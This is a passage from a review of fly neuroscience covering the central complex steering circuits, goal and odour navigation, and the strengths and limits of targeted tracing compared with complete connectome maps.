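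When the team blocked the output of EPG neurons, the fan-shaped body still had a bump, but the bump no longer followed a visual cue. This confirms that the travel signal gets its reference direction from the compass. For technical reasons, the team imaged PFR neurons, which receive more synapses from hΔB neurons than from any other type.

*Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space* (Lu, Behbahani and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar account. Lyu and Maimon worked on both studies, so the two are not independent. The paper identifies PFNd and PFNv as cells that combine heading with the velocity of a walking fly, and concludes that the two signals are multiplied. Lu's *Changing Frames of Reference in the Fly* reports that disturbing the PFNd neurons made flies less accurate in a path-integration task. This suggests that the fly uses the travel signal, whereas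 imaging can show only that the signal exists.

Theorists had already proposed vector addition, and imaging suggested that the hΔB bump marks the direction of travel. The connectome supplied the vectors' angles, which could have contradicted the theory. If hΔB neurons had sent their output to the same column in which they receive input, all four vectors would have pointed forwards and the circuit could not have represented backward travel.

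### A steering circuit predicted from shifted copies

In 1962, Horst Mittelstaedt suggested that an insect might steer like a servomotor, which measures the angle between its position and a target and turns at a rate that depends on the sine of that angle. The 2017 bee model showed how neurons could do this with two copies of the heading signal, one shifted left and one right.

The hemibrain connectome contains neurons that fit this plan. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* describes three types of PFL neuron, which collect heading signals in the bridge and pass through the fan-shaped body on their way out of the central complex. Their displacement between the two structures differs:

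| Type | Approximate shift of the heading signal | Output | Role suggested by the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFL1 | 45° | Mostly one side of the brain | None as specific |
| PFL2 | 180° | Both sides | Forward walking |
| PFL3 | 90° | Mostly one side of the brain | Turning towards a goal |

The outputs lie in the lateral accessory lobes, regions beside the central complex that contain neurons involved in steering. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods*, a 2023 review, lists half a dozen models in which PFL3 neurons compare the heading with a goal. One of these models, from *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* (2021), uses EPG-to-PFL3 connections taken directly from fly databases.

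The models shared the same general plan but differed on whether PFL3 neurons excite or inhibit their targets. Eckstein and colleagues' classifier predicted that all 13 PFL3 neurons that are complete in the hemibrain release acetylcholine, which is usually excitatory. It made the same prediction for the PFL2 neurons.

### How the comparison produces a turn

Let *H* be the heading and *G* the goal, with angles increasing clockwise. Each column φ of the fan-shaped body contains a PFL3 neuron that promotes right turns and another that promotes left turns. Both receive the same goal signal, cos(φ − *G*). The heading signal reaches the right-turn neuron with a clockwise shift *s*, as cos(φ − *H* − *s*), and the left-turn neuron with an equal anticlockwise shift, as cos(φ − *H* + *s*).

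If the neurons only added these signals, the circuit would not work. The cosines would average to zero around the ring on both sides, and changing the goal would never create a difference between left and right. The response has to be nonlinear. Squaring is the easiest case to calculate, and for a right-turn neuron it gives:

[cos(φ − *H* − *s*) + cos(φ − *G*)]² = cos²(φ − *H* − *s*) + cos²(φ − *G*) + 2 cos(φ − *H* − *s*) cos(φ − *G*)

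Averaged over evenly spaced columns, each squared cosine equals 1/2 and the last term equals cos(*G* − *H* − *s*). The average activity on the two sides, *R* and *L*, is therefore:

*R* = 1 + cos(*G* − *H* − *s*)

*L* = 1 + cos(*G* − *H* + *s*)

*R* − *L* = 2 sin *s* sin(*G* − *H*)

The difference is positive when the goal is to the right and negative when it is to the left, so it always turns the fly towards the goal. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, give the shift in the hemibrain as 67.5°, not the 90° reported earlier. With that value, the formulas give:

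| Goal relative to heading | *R* | *L* | *R* − *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 |
| 30° right | 1.79 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 90° right | 1.92 | 0.08 | 1.85 |
| 150° right | 1.13 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Directly behind | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 90° left | 0.08 | 1.92 | −1.85 |

The size of the shift changes only the strength of the turn. Correcting the shift from 90° to 67.5° lowers the factor 2 sin *s* from 2 to 1.85, but the balance point stays at the goal.

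Real PFL3 neurons do not square their input, because squaring would make them fire in response to strongly negative input. The 2024 studies used functions that stay low for weak input and rise more steeply for stronger input. These functions produce nearly the same sine-shaped turning signal as squaring.

### Finding the goal signal

The wiring showed where goal neurons should connect, but dozens of neuron types remained candidates. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested one of them, the FC2 neurons, which synapse onto PFL3 neurons in the fan-shaped body. The flies walked on a ball in view of a bright bar that moved as they turned. In this setting, flies often hold an arbitrary direction relative to the bar for hundreds of body lengths, a behaviour called menotaxis.

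While a fly walks steadily towards its goal, its heading and goal are the same, so a bump at a constant position could represent either. The team separated them by suddenly moving the bar 90° and holding it there for two seconds. They analysed trials in which the fly later turned back to its earlier heading, assuming that its goal had not changed. On average, the EPG bump moved by about 90° and the FC2 bump stayed where it was. The strict criteria for selecting these trials kept only 7% of the total, but looser criteria that kept 59% gave much the same result.

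To test whether the FC2 bump affects steering, the team used a laser to activate FC2 neurons at two sites separated by about half the width of the fan-shaped body. Activating the two sites made flies walk in directions that differed by 166° on average, close to the 173° expected from the positions of the laser. Control flies without the light-sensitive channel showed no such separation. Activating one site also reduced activity in the other columns, which may help the fly keep to one goal at a time.

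Stimulating the same site made different flies head in different directions relative to the bar. This fits the earlier finding that each fly has its own offset between the scene and the compass, since the goal bump seems to use the compass's coordinates. The bump in FC2 neurons sometimes drifted while the fly kept its course, so the goal may be stored in the synapses that drive these neurons rather than in the neurons themselves.

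### Recording and controlling PFL3 neurons

Mussells Pires and colleagues next recorded from individual PFL3 neurons during menotaxis. Each neuron had a preferred heading, but its firing also depended on the goal. Neurons that promote left turns responded most strongly to heading when the goal was 50° to 70° to the left of the preferred heading, and right-turn neurons showed the opposite pattern. The team described the firing rate as:

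rate = *f*[cos(*H* − *H*pref) + *d* cos(*G* − *G*pref)]

*H*pref and *G*pref are the neuron's preferred heading and goal, and *d* is the strength of the goal signal relative to the heading signal, estimated at 0.63. The function *f* came from the measured relation between voltage and firing. The equation accounted for 95% of the variation in the averaged responses but only about 30% of the moment-to-moment variation, probably because spike counts are noisy.

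The recordings also gave an independent estimate of the wiring's main angle. The fitted difference between preferred goal and preferred heading was 48°, in the direction the connectome predicts but smaller than the predicted 67.5°. The team suggests that errors in estimating the preferred headings could account for some of the gap.

A model of all 24 PFL3 neurons used angles from the connectome and other parameters from the recordings. Its balance point differed from the goal with a standard deviation of 0.06° across all goal directions. Real flies are far less precise, so the connectome's symmetry does not appear to limit their precision.

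Imaging the ends of the PFL3 axons supported the model. Activity on each side was highest when the fly's heading was about 70° from its goal, close to the 67.5° at which *R* and *L* peak in the squared version. Activity rose on the right relative to the left about 100 milliseconds before a right turn. Activating the PFL3 axons on one side made flies turn towards that side, although this failed in 8% of trials, perhaps because later stages of the circuit can block the command.

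PFL1 neurons provided a useful control. Strongly activating them on one side did not make flies turn, even though they resemble PFL3 neurons in shape and also carry a shifted heading signal to one side of the brain. A rule based only on shifted copies of the heading signal might have predicted that they steer too. Gorko (2025), in *PFL1 neurons transform a vector from an allocentric reference frame*, proposes that PFL1 neurons convert a vector from compass coordinates to body coordinates, which need not produce a turn directly.

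In their final experiment, Mussells Pires and colleagues tested whether flies need PFL3 neurons to hold a goal. Air blew from a fixed direction in the virtual world for 30 seconds, and the flies turned into it. They then stopped the air and moved the bar by 180°, so a fly that just kept walking would go the wrong way. Normal flies often turned back to the remembered wind direction, and some did so for all six directions tested. Flies with blocked EPG neurons could still face the wind while it blew but did not return to its direction afterwards.

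The available genetic tools reached only about ten of the 24 PFL3 neurons. Blocking these neurons reduced the number of directions that flies held correctly by 0.55 to 1.33. The effect is small, but the model predicts a loss of this size when 7 to 17 neurons are silent. Silencing all 24 would be a stricter test of the model.

### The problem of facing exactly the wrong way

A flaw in the comparison is that *R* and *L* are equal both when the fly faces the goal and when the goal is directly behind it. A fly could not keep facing directly away from its goal for long, because any small deviation would produce a turn, but the turn would start slowly. Westeinde and colleagues looked for this slow start and instead found that flies turned quickly when they faced away from their goal. Moving the scene by 180° produced turns at least as fast as moving it by 90°.

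The heading signal in PFL2 neurons is shifted by 180°, so it lines up with the goal signal when the fly faces directly away from its goal. Imaging in 33 flies confirmed that PFL2 activity was highest in that direction and lowest when the fly faced its goal.

Each PFL2 neuron sends output to both sides of the brain, so it cannot specify a left or right turn. It can still make a turn faster if the neurons it targets respond nonlinearly. Suppose the right and left target neurons receive inputs of 3 and 2 from PFL3 neurons and square them. Their outputs are 9 and 4, a difference of 5. If PFL2 neurons add 2 to both inputs, the outputs become 25 and 16, and the difference grows to 9.

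Westeinde and colleagues tested the effect of activating PFL2 neurons by giving them an ATP-sensitive channel and releasing ATP onto them. The flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction, and those that had been walking forwards stepped backwards. Researchers had correctly used the connectome to identify PFL2 neurons as cells that affect steering, but had wrongly proposed from the wiring that they promote forward walking.

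In the team's model, PFL2 neurons strengthen turns when the fly's heading is far from its goal and leave them gentle when it is close, which prevents the fly from repeatedly overshooting. The experiments show that PFL2 activity and turning speed rise together, but the evidence for less overshooting comes from the simulation.

The team also found where the nonlinearity needed for the comparison arises. In both PFL2 and PFL3 neurons, the goal changed how strongly firing rate, but not membrane voltage, depended on heading. The nonlinearity must therefore arise mainly when the neuron converts voltage into spikes. Counting synapses could not have revealed this step, which the circuit needs in order to steer.

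Steering can also vary while the wiring stays the same. Flies corrected for some movements of the scene and ignored others. The voltage of their PFL2 and PFL3 neurons changed more when they had been holding a steady course and corrected for the movement than when they had been wandering and ignored it. Westeinde and colleagues suggest that the brain scales the inputs to these neurons according to how committed the fly is to its goal.

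### From the brain to the legs

PFL3 neurons pass the steering signal to descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord, where the leg circuits are. Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues studied two types of descending neuron, DNa01 and DNa02, in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025). In the nerve-cord connectome, DNa02 makes more direct synapses onto motor neurons than DNa01 does, and the two types share few targets, so the team expected them to have different functions.

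Recordings from walking flies confirmed this. The same change in firing predicted a larger but briefer turn for DNa02 than for DNa01, and DNa02 usually became active earlier. In four flies, the team recorded from the left and right copies of DNa02 at once. The fly's turning speed was almost exactly proportional to the difference between their firing rates, which is the kind of comparison assumed in the PFL3 model.

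The team next tested whether a change in the compass alone could activate DNa02. They released ATP onto PEN1 neurons to make the EPG bump jump, as if the fly had turned. In 40% of trials, the fly then turned, bringing the bump back to its earlier position. DNa02 often fired a burst just before these turns, and on average the left copy became more active only when the fly turned left. The experiment links the compass to a neuron two synapses away, but the stimulus acts so early in the circuit that other routes to DNa02 might contribute.

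The brain connectome suggests that inputs that excite one copy of DNa02 tend to come with inhibition of the other, an arrangement the team compares to a see-saw. Either change alone would create a difference between left and right, and together they make it larger. The paired recordings fit this idea, since the activity of the two copies changed in opposite directions during turns.

### Steering back to an odour

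Unlike a bright bar, many of the things a fly looks for are not steady landmarks. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, tested whether flies also use goal directions to follow an odour plume. In the standard account, plume following is mostly reflexive. The insect moves upwind when it smells the odour and zigzags across the wind when it loses it.

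The flies walked in darkness on a ball, in a virtual world where air blew from a constant direction. Whenever a fly entered an invisible corridor 50 millimetres wide, the air carried the smell of cider vinegar. The flies followed one edge of the corridor. They left the odour after about five seconds on average, wandered outside, and then came back, sometimes from hundreds of millimetres away. Their return paths were shorter and more direct than those of simulated flies that combined the same steps and turns at random.

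Reflexes alone could still explain some returns, so the team changed the corridor's angle to the wind. When the corridor ran straight across the wind, flies returned to the edge they were following by walking downwind, against their usual tendency. In another test, the team removed the odour while the fly was outside the corridor. The fly kept heading in the direction it had previously used to return, even after passing where the edge had been. This suggests a memory of direction, not of distance or place.

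Imaging then showed that the FC2 bump signals the direction back to the edge when the fly is outside the plume. The connectome contributed indirectly. Earlier work had used it to identify FC2 neurons as a possible source of goal signals, and the experimenters needed that identification to know which neurons to image.

### Which features of the wiring matter

The fly's steering circuit has a regular layout, but a regular layout may not be essential. Mitchell and Webb (2026), in *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, derived five rules for circuits that steer by the same method:

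1. The preferred directions of the compass neurons must surround the full circle, with no gap of 180° or more.
2. Each steering neuron takes its direction from the compass neurons that supply it.
3. Goal neurons group left-turn and right-turn neurons into pairs or sets by connecting to both.
4. A goal neuron's direction lies between the directions of the left-turn and right-turn neurons it contacts.
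5. The directions of the goal neurons must also surround the full circle.

A circuit can steer toward a goal with only three compass neurons, three goal neurons and six steering neurons. To test the limits of the rules, Mitchell and Webb designed an irregular circuit with four compass neurons at 10°, 90°, 200° and 350° and unequal numbers of left-turn and right-turn neurons. After an algorithm adjusted the connection strengths, the circuit followed a randomly changing goal. But when the goal moved slowly and smoothly, the simulated animal turned in steps, whereas circuits with evenly spaced compass directions followed the goal closely.

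The slow test also exposed the failure of a circuit that broke the rules. With compass neurons only at 0°, 60° and 120°, a simulated animal mostly switched between two headings, near 60° and 240°. It had seemed to follow the random goal fairly well only because that goal changed so rapidly. Good performance on one task may therefore be weak evidence that a model's wiring is right.

The rules apply to the simplest form of steering. Mitchell and Webb left out the PFL2 neurons and did not examine the problem of facing directly away from the goal. Other modellers now use the same comparison in their own models. For example, *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits* (2026) bases its simulation of how insects scan their surroundings on this comparison.

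The framework separates the features of a connectome that steering requires from those that merely stand out. Some PFL3 neurons sample more than one part of the compass, and the bridge represents most headings twice, but a circuit without these features could steer just as well. The double representation is useful elsewhere, because PEN neurons need both copies to shift the compass bump when the fly turns.

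## What targeted tracing and complete maps each deliver

Research on steering drew heavily on the hemibrain, a connectome of much of one fly's central brain that was not made for that purpose. Experimenters took from it the angles of the travel vectors, the shift of the PFL3 neurons and the candidates for goal neurons. The team that traced the compass in 2020 had instead followed only the types of neuron it already suspected were involved. Both approaches have produced some predictions that later experiments confirmed and some that did not hold up.

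### Two maps of the retina

In 2011, two teams published electron-microscope studies of the mammalian retina. Briggman and colleagues traced 30 cells to find out whether starburst cells on a ganglion cell's null side make more synapses onto it. Anderson and colleagues set out to make a map that others could explore, rather than to answer a single question. Their map, RC1, covers a column of rabbit retina a quarter of a millimetre across.

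The team's microscope took 3,000 pictures a day for five months and produced 16.5 terabytes of data. They stained about every thirtieth section for molecules such as GABA and glycine, so they could classify cells by chemistry as well as shape. While the rabbit was still alive, they had also injected its eye with a marker that enters active cells, then shown it flickering lights for 90 minutes. The column contained 284 bipolar cells, 285 amacrine cells and the cell bodies of 18 confirmed ganglion cells.

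Exploring RC1 revealed connections that nobody had been testing for. Physiologists knew the AII amacrine cell mainly as part of the night-vision pathway. In RC1 it had at least 17 distinct ways of exchanging signals with other cells, and some of its inputs came from bipolar cells that serve daylight vision. The team also found long chains of amacrine cells, probably linked by synapses between starburst cells. By then they had made 300,000 annotations, and they expected that analyzing the column adequately would take many years and more than a million annotations.

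RC1 could not easily have settled the question about starburst wiring. Its activity marker showed how strongly a cell had responded to flicker, but not which direction of motion it preferred. Starburst cells are also about as wide as the column, so most would have branches outside it. Briggman and colleagues knew their question beforehand, so they recorded cells' preferred directions before imaging the tissue, and imaged a somewhat larger patch.

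### How one kind of map becomes the other

Images made for one question can serve others. Kim and colleagues, and later Greene and colleagues, used the 2011 mouse images to study the order of bipolar inputs along starburst branches. Together they traced 466 bipolar axons and 156 starburst cells, far more than the original study had. But the surface stain suited the original question better than the new one, so the later teams had to rely on contact area.

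Complete maps can also grow out of targeted projects. *The connectome of an insect brain* (2023) maps the brain of a fly larva. Earlier studies of particular circuits had already traced 1,054 of its neurons, and the team reconstructed the remaining 1,507 in the same images. For FlyWire, the whole-brain map of an adult fly, research groups first proofread the neurons that interested them, and central teams and volunteers did most of the rest (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024).

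Targeted work continues after a map comes out. For *A comprehensive neuroanatomical survey of the Drosophila Lobula Plate Tangential Neurons*, proofreaders went back to 58 large visual neurons in the hemibrain and spent months attaching loose fragments. They aimed to identify the receiving cell for 40% of each neuron's outputs, or 30% for the neurons that needed the most work.

Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, object to building maps only from such requests, because coverage then follows the interests of individual groups, leaving some regions well reconstructed and others missing entirely. Their hemibrain project therefore covered everything in its volume.

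### Scale, labour and omissions

The hemibrain contains about 25,000 neurons and 20 million chemical synapses, and about 3,000 of its neurons belong to the central complex. Proofreading took more than 50 person-years over roughly two calendar years. The resulting table of who connects to whom, divided by brain region, takes up only 26 megabytes. Finding a neuron's partners used to take months of genetic labelling or tracing, and now takes seconds with a database search. Scheffer and colleagues compare this change to the one in genetics, when laboratories stopped sequencing single genes and began to consult public genomes.

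They give two further reasons for tracing everything. Genetic labelling can miss whole cell types, while a dense map allows a census of them. The circuits in a dense map also all come from one animal, so differences between brain regions cannot result from differences in age, diet or time of day.

The hemibrain map leaves out electrical synapses, which the imaging could not resolve, and does not separate glia into individual cells. It also omits synapses from a neuron onto itself, which exist in flies but are so rare that most automatic detections of them are errors. Neurons that run past the edge of the volume are cut off. This affects the central complex because the volume lacks most of the left-hand regions that exchange signals with it.

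Labour per neuron has fallen quickly. *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for 'ON' motion detection* (Takemura, Nern and colleagues, 2017) took about 10,000 hours for some 900 neurons in a small part of the fly's visual system, or roughly eleven hours each. More than half of that time went into marking synapses by hand. If a person-year is 2,000 hours, the hemibrain took about four hours per neuron. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), which maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord, reports 44 person-years for 166,691 neurons, or about half an hour each by the same conversion.

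These averages include large neurons, small neurons and fragments, but the fall is too large for that mix to explain. Tracing only a few cells therefore saves less labour than it did in 2011. It can still save microscope time, since imaging the male fly took 13 months on seven microscopes.

| Project | Neurons traced | Share of the imaged tissue | Effort | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
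| Briggman and colleagues, mouse retina | 30 | About 11% of the starburst cells, few others | 13,000 imaging steps | Do null-side starburst cells make more synapses? | Yes, by nearly 13 to 1 |
| Anderson and colleagues, rabbit retina (RC1) | About 600 classified, tracing unfinished | All cell bodies, some of the connections | 5 months of imaging, 300,000 annotations | None fixed in advance | New inputs to the AII cell, chains of amacrine cells |
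| Takemura and colleagues, fly visual system | More than 900 | Seven columns, almost everything | 10,000 hours | Which cells supply the T4 motion detectors? | Eight types supply over 96% of the input |
| Turner-Evans and colleagues, fly compass | Several of each suspected type | Source known for about 60% of inputs | At least two people per neuron | Do the cells connect as a ring attractor requires? | Largely yes |
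| Scheffer and colleagues, hemibrain | About 25,000 | 16% to 85% of connections, depending on region | Over 50 person-years | None fixed in advance | A census and a searchable map |
| *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, male fly | 166,691 | Nearly all neurons | 44 person-years, 13 months of imaging | How do the sexes differ? | Mainly in higher brain regions |

### Cells that nobody had asked about

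*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* shows what a complete map adds to earlier studies of the same circuit. Two small groups of neurons, EPGt and P6-8P9, contact only the outer ends of the protocerebral bridge, where they may close a gap in the ring. Another type brings signals into the bridge from regions involved in movement. The map also contains more candidate sleep-promoting neurons than anyone had reported, many of them connected in both directions with dopamine neurons that keep the fly awake. Some output pathways reach regions associated with feeding and egg-laying, which suggests that the central complex has roles beyond navigation.

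A team that traced only suspected compass neurons would probably have missed most of these cells. Some had no known function in 2021, including the EL neurons, whose pattern of connections was almost the same as that of the EPG neurons. Four years later, Plitt and colleagues identified the EL neurons' role in learning after searching the hemibrain for a source of octopamine. The complete map made the cells easy to find once somebody was looking for that source.

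In other cases, the wiring suggested the question. Kyllmann and Keesey describe two subtypes of a visual neuron called TuTuA. Each receives input from one of two pathways that carry information about fly-sized objects, and each inhibits the other pathway. This arrangement looked like a toggle switch, and further connections suggested that aggression might flip it. Experiments showed that aggressive behaviour does depend on the switch. In another project, researchers predicted from the wiring that a group of eight neurons would influence the fly's escape circuit, and activating them did make the escape neurons more excitable.

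It is hard to know how reliable such predictions are, because Kyllmann and Keesey have collected mostly successes and nobody seems to have counted the failures. At least one suggestion based on the central complex map, that PFL2 neurons promote forward walking, turned out to be wrong.

### Showing that a connection is missing

If two cells are both well traced, targeted tracing can show that one does not contact the other. Turner-Evans and colleagues used it to find that PEG neurons do not synapse directly onto EPG neurons in the ellipsoid body, and the hemibrain connectome later showed the same. But about 40% of the inputs were untraced, so they could not rule out other sources. Doing that requires a map that identifies nearly every partner.

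How nearly complete the hemibrain is depends on the region. Scheffer and colleagues measured the percentage of synapses for which both the sending and the receiving side belong to a traced neuron. If that percentage is treated as the chance of catching each synapse, and the misses are independent, one can estimate how often the map would miss a connection of five synapses altogether:

| Region | Synapses with both sides traced | Chance of missing all five synapses |
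|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid body | 81% | 0.02% |
| Fan-shaped body | 62% | 0.8% |
| Protocerebral bridge | 55% | 1.8% |
| Right lateral accessory lobe | 38% | 9% |
| Right lateral horn | 19% | 35% |

Failing to find a connection in the ellipsoid body is therefore good evidence that none exists, while failing to find one in the lateral horn, a region that processes smells, is weak evidence. *Information flow, cell types and stereotypy in a full olfactory connectome* reviewed lateral horn neurons individually before comparing their connections.

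Missed synapses are not fully independent, because a detached twig takes all its synapses with it. *The connectome of an insect brain* argues that this rarely hides a strong connection. Fly neurons usually contact the same partner on several branches, so a lost twig mostly makes a connection look weaker. The central complex team checked this by comparing maps made after different amounts of proofreading. Proofreading beyond the level applied to the whole region hardly changed the relative strengths of connections between cell types.

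### The fly's motion detectors, traced twice

Kyllmann and Keesey credit an early partial reconstruction with sharpening the competing models of how flies detect motion. The reconstruction concerned T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges. These cells receive their input in the medulla, a region behind the eye made of repeated columns that each handle one small part of the view. Each column has about four T4 cells, one for each of four directions of motion.

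A T4 cell has to compare signals from neighbouring points at different times, as a starburst branch does. The tracers therefore looked for two inputs with slightly displaced receptive fields. In 2013 they seemed to have found them in two cell types, Mi1 and Tm3, which supplied most of the input synapses they had identified. In about 70% of cases, the displacement lined up with the T4 cell's preferred direction.

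Later recordings fitted this account poorly. Mi1 responded later than Tm3, but only by about 15 milliseconds, which is probably too short a delay for T4, which responds best to about one cycle per second. The order of the responses matched a veto like Barlow and Levick's, but that mechanism needs one excitatory and one inhibitory input. Both Mi1 and Tm3 appear to release acetylcholine, so both probably excite T4.

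In a later study, Takemura and colleagues used finer images and reconstructed seven neighbouring columns instead of one. Mi1 and Tm3 were still the largest sources of input to T4, with 35% and 16% of the synapses. Mi4, Mi9 and C3 together supplied another 24%, although the 2013 map had shown only four to six synapses from each. Most of their synapses lie near the edges of the T4 dendrites, outside the one column traced densely in 2013. TmY15 and CT1, which nobody had previously identified as T4 inputs, supplied about 15% more.

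The inputs also contact different parts of the T4 dendrite: Mi9 the tips, Mi1 and Tm3 the middle, and Mi4, C3 and CT1 the base. The three types at the base probably inhibit T4, because they appear to use GABA. Combined with excitation further along the dendrite, this inhibition could suppress the response to motion in the null direction. Other inputs are positioned to strengthen the response to motion in the preferred direction. Imaging had recently shown that T4 cells use both mechanisms.

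The fuller map did not show whether the original displacement was real. Tm3 branches spread beyond the seven columns, and the eight Tm3 cells that supplied one of the T4 cells were between 42% and 100% complete. With only one fully reconstructed T4 cell for each direction, the team could not run a statistical test. Takemura and colleagues wrote that they could "neither confirm nor refute" the earlier result, and no longer treated the displacement as the core of the motion detector. For this one measurement, the team's sparser 2013 tracing was better because it covered a wider area, following Tm3 cells and the cells that supply them across 18 surrounding columns.

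The first reconstruction was still useful. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* says that the early reconstructions of T4 and a related cell type "launched a decade of experiments" on how the cells detect direction. But the case is also a warning about targeted tracing, because the 2013 team found a plausible pair of inputs and a displacement of the right kind while missing or underestimating about 40% of the cell's input.

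### Six insects at two resolutions

A complete map of one animal does not show which of its details are typical. Kyllmann and Keesey report that about a third of the cell types in the hemibrain could not be matched reliably to types in FlyWire. Mapping more animals would help, but proofreading FlyWire took about 33 person-years.

Gillet, Sayre and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*, describe a way to compare circuits that needs less high-resolution imaging than a complete map. They imaged six species: a locust, a cockroach, an earwig, a praying mantis, an army ant and a sweat bee. In each animal, the team took coarse images of the whole central complex, with pixels of about 40 to 50 nanometres, which show a neuron's main branches but not its synapses. In the same sections, they took fine images, at 8 to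 12 nanometres, of selected compartments along the path of a few repeated units.

People traced the main branches by hand, often in minutes per neuron. Software segmented the finely imaged compartments, and the traced branches linked the pieces. On average, this approach made imaging about 4.5 times faster than imaging everything at fine resolution. For the three animals in this estimate, it saved at least 362 days of microscope time, though the locust alone still took 78 days.

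All six species have neurons like the fly's compass cells, with nearly the same projections between the bridge and the ellipsoid body. Their last common ancestor lived more than 400 million years ago. The bee and the ant have four such cells per column, as the fly does, while the other four species have three.

So far, Gillet and colleagues have analysed synapses only in the bee. Bee PEG neurons synapse directly onto EPG neurons, whereas in the fly the same loop runs through PEN neurons. Modellers once assumed the fly had this direct connection. A complete map of one fly brain could not have shown that this part of the circuit varies between insects.

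The method works because the central complex has a repeating structure and anatomists already know where its neurons run. Gillet and colleagues assume that the columns they imaged only coarsely are connected like the ones they sampled, so they could miss an exception in an unsampled column. An expert also has to choose where to take the fine images while the microscope is running, and in the bee some fibre bundles were lost because the images did not cover them. Neurons that enter from outside the region are only partly visible.

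### Looking for the ring without the hypothesis

An analyst who had the hemibrain but had never heard of a ring attractor would start with a large table of synapse counts. Shan and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes*, show the part of this table for EPG and PEN neurons. When the neurons are in arbitrary order, the entries look random. Grouping the neurons by type reveals which types connect strongly, but not the ring. Diagonal bands, the mark of a ring, appear only when the neurons within each type are ordered by preferred direction. Anatomists had worked out that order by hand from the positions of the neurons' branches and recordings of their tuning.

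The order is hard to find by trial and error. If eight neurons form a ring in which each connects only to its two neighbours, there are 40,320 ways to list them, and only 16 produce the bands. The fly has about 50 EPG neurons, and their synapse counts are irregular, so no order gives a perfect pattern.

Shan and Litwin-Kumar developed a method that recovers the order from the connections. It gives each neuron a position in an abstract five-dimensional space and predicts the number of synapses from neuron *i* to neuron *j* as:

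expected synapses = *B* + *A* exp(−*k* *d*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two neurons' positions, while *A*, *B* and *k* take separate values for each pair of cell types. A computer adjusts the positions and these values until the predicted counts match the real ones as closely as possible. The separate values account for the overall strength of connections between types, so the positions can represent the pattern within each type. When the team used the same values for all types, the positions mostly reflected differences between types and the circle did not appear.

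The second step searches for an ordering of the neurons and a two-dimensional projection of the five-dimensional space that together bring the neurons as close as possible to evenly spaced points on a circle. Most cell types in the central complex fitted a circle better than random positions did. When the team ran the method on 8,145 neurons from across the hemibrain, central complex types dominated the top of the ranking, so one can find the ring without knowing where in the brain to look.

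The method still needs considerable guidance. Researchers have to supply the cell types, choose the circle as the target and leave out types with fewer than ten neurons. To detect the displaced connections that move the compass bump, the team had to add a rotation to the model and separate left-hand from right-hand cells. These choices amount to a hypothesis about what kind of pattern to look for, though a weaker one than a ring attractor.

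It can also lead to discoveries. Shan and Litwin-Kumar used the same positions to ask whether neurons that carry visual signals into the central brain preserve the layout of the visual field. In several types, the connections preserve this layout even though the axons show no sign of it.

A circle in the wiring does not reveal what the circuit is for. PEG neurons lie on a circle because of their connections to other neuron types, although they have no ring-like connections among themselves. Researchers needed recordings and experiments on living flies to show that the circle represents heading and that the network can hold a bump of activity without input.

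Analyses with even less guidance give more general results. Kyllmann and Keesey report that about 30% of fly neurons belong to a "rich club" of highly connected cells that preferentially connect to one another, compared with 4% in *C. elegans*. Such figures depend on how many synapses are required to count as a connection. Most also don't distinguish excitation from inhibition, so they could not be used to tell a ring attractor from many other networks.

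### Criticisms of wiring diagrams

Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder argued in 2013 that a wiring diagram is necessary for understanding a circuit but does not determine what the circuit does. Marder had spent decades studying a group of about 30 neurons that controls a crab's stomach. Physiologists knew its connections well, but neuromodulators could make the same neurons produce different rhythms. Kyllmann and Keesey similarly conclude that in the fly, wiring has been "necessary but rarely sufficient".

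The criticism applies to both strategies, but researchers can avoid it in a targeted study by choosing a question that synapse counts can answer. People use a complete map to ask all kinds of questions, including many that depend on synaptic strength or recent experience. Stanley Heinze, a co-author of the six-insect study, raised this problem when he reviewed *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*. The synapses from visual ring neurons onto the compass change with what a fly sees, and the hemibrain fly had probably never seen polarised skylight. Some of the differences in connection strength on the map might therefore reflect that fly's life in a laboratory.

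One reply is to combine the wiring with knowledge of what the circuit is for. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a simulated network with the measured connections of the fly's motion pathways. The researchers didn't know the properties of individual neurons or the strength of each synapse, so they estimated them by training the network to detect motion. The trained network correctly predicted that separate pathways respond to light and dark, and that T4 cells are direction-selective.

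Defenders of complete maps see this as showing how much can be predicted from wiring. Kyllmann and Keesey conclude more cautiously that wiring constrains activity but doesn't determine it, since the network still had to be trained. The researchers also knew what task to train it on only because decades of recordings had established that the circuit detects motion.

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made a different criticism by applying common neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old microprocessor running three video games. They had its complete wiring and could record from every transistor. Removing transistors one at a time revealed some that only one game needed, but this did not mean that those transistors represented anything about the game. The methods found many patterns but did not recover the hierarchy of parts, such as registers and adders, that engineers use to describe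 the chip.

This is mainly a criticism of analysing data without good hypotheses, a problem that more data would not solve. Kyllmann and Keesey use a microprocessor to argue nearly the opposite, that nobody could reverse-engineer one without its wiring diagram. The two claims are compatible, because an engineer who suspected that part of the chip was an adder could use the diagram to check, much as physiologists used tracing to check the connections that a ring attractor requires.

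Simulation can partly remove the need for a prior hypothesis about each cell. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a model of the male fly's nerve cord that researchers used to search for neurons that can generate rhythms. The model predicted that activating DNb08, a descending neuron nobody had tested, would produce rhythmic leg movements, and experiments in flies confirmed this. The search covered many neurons, but the researchers had decided in advance to look for rhythms.

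### Why these circuits were favourable cases

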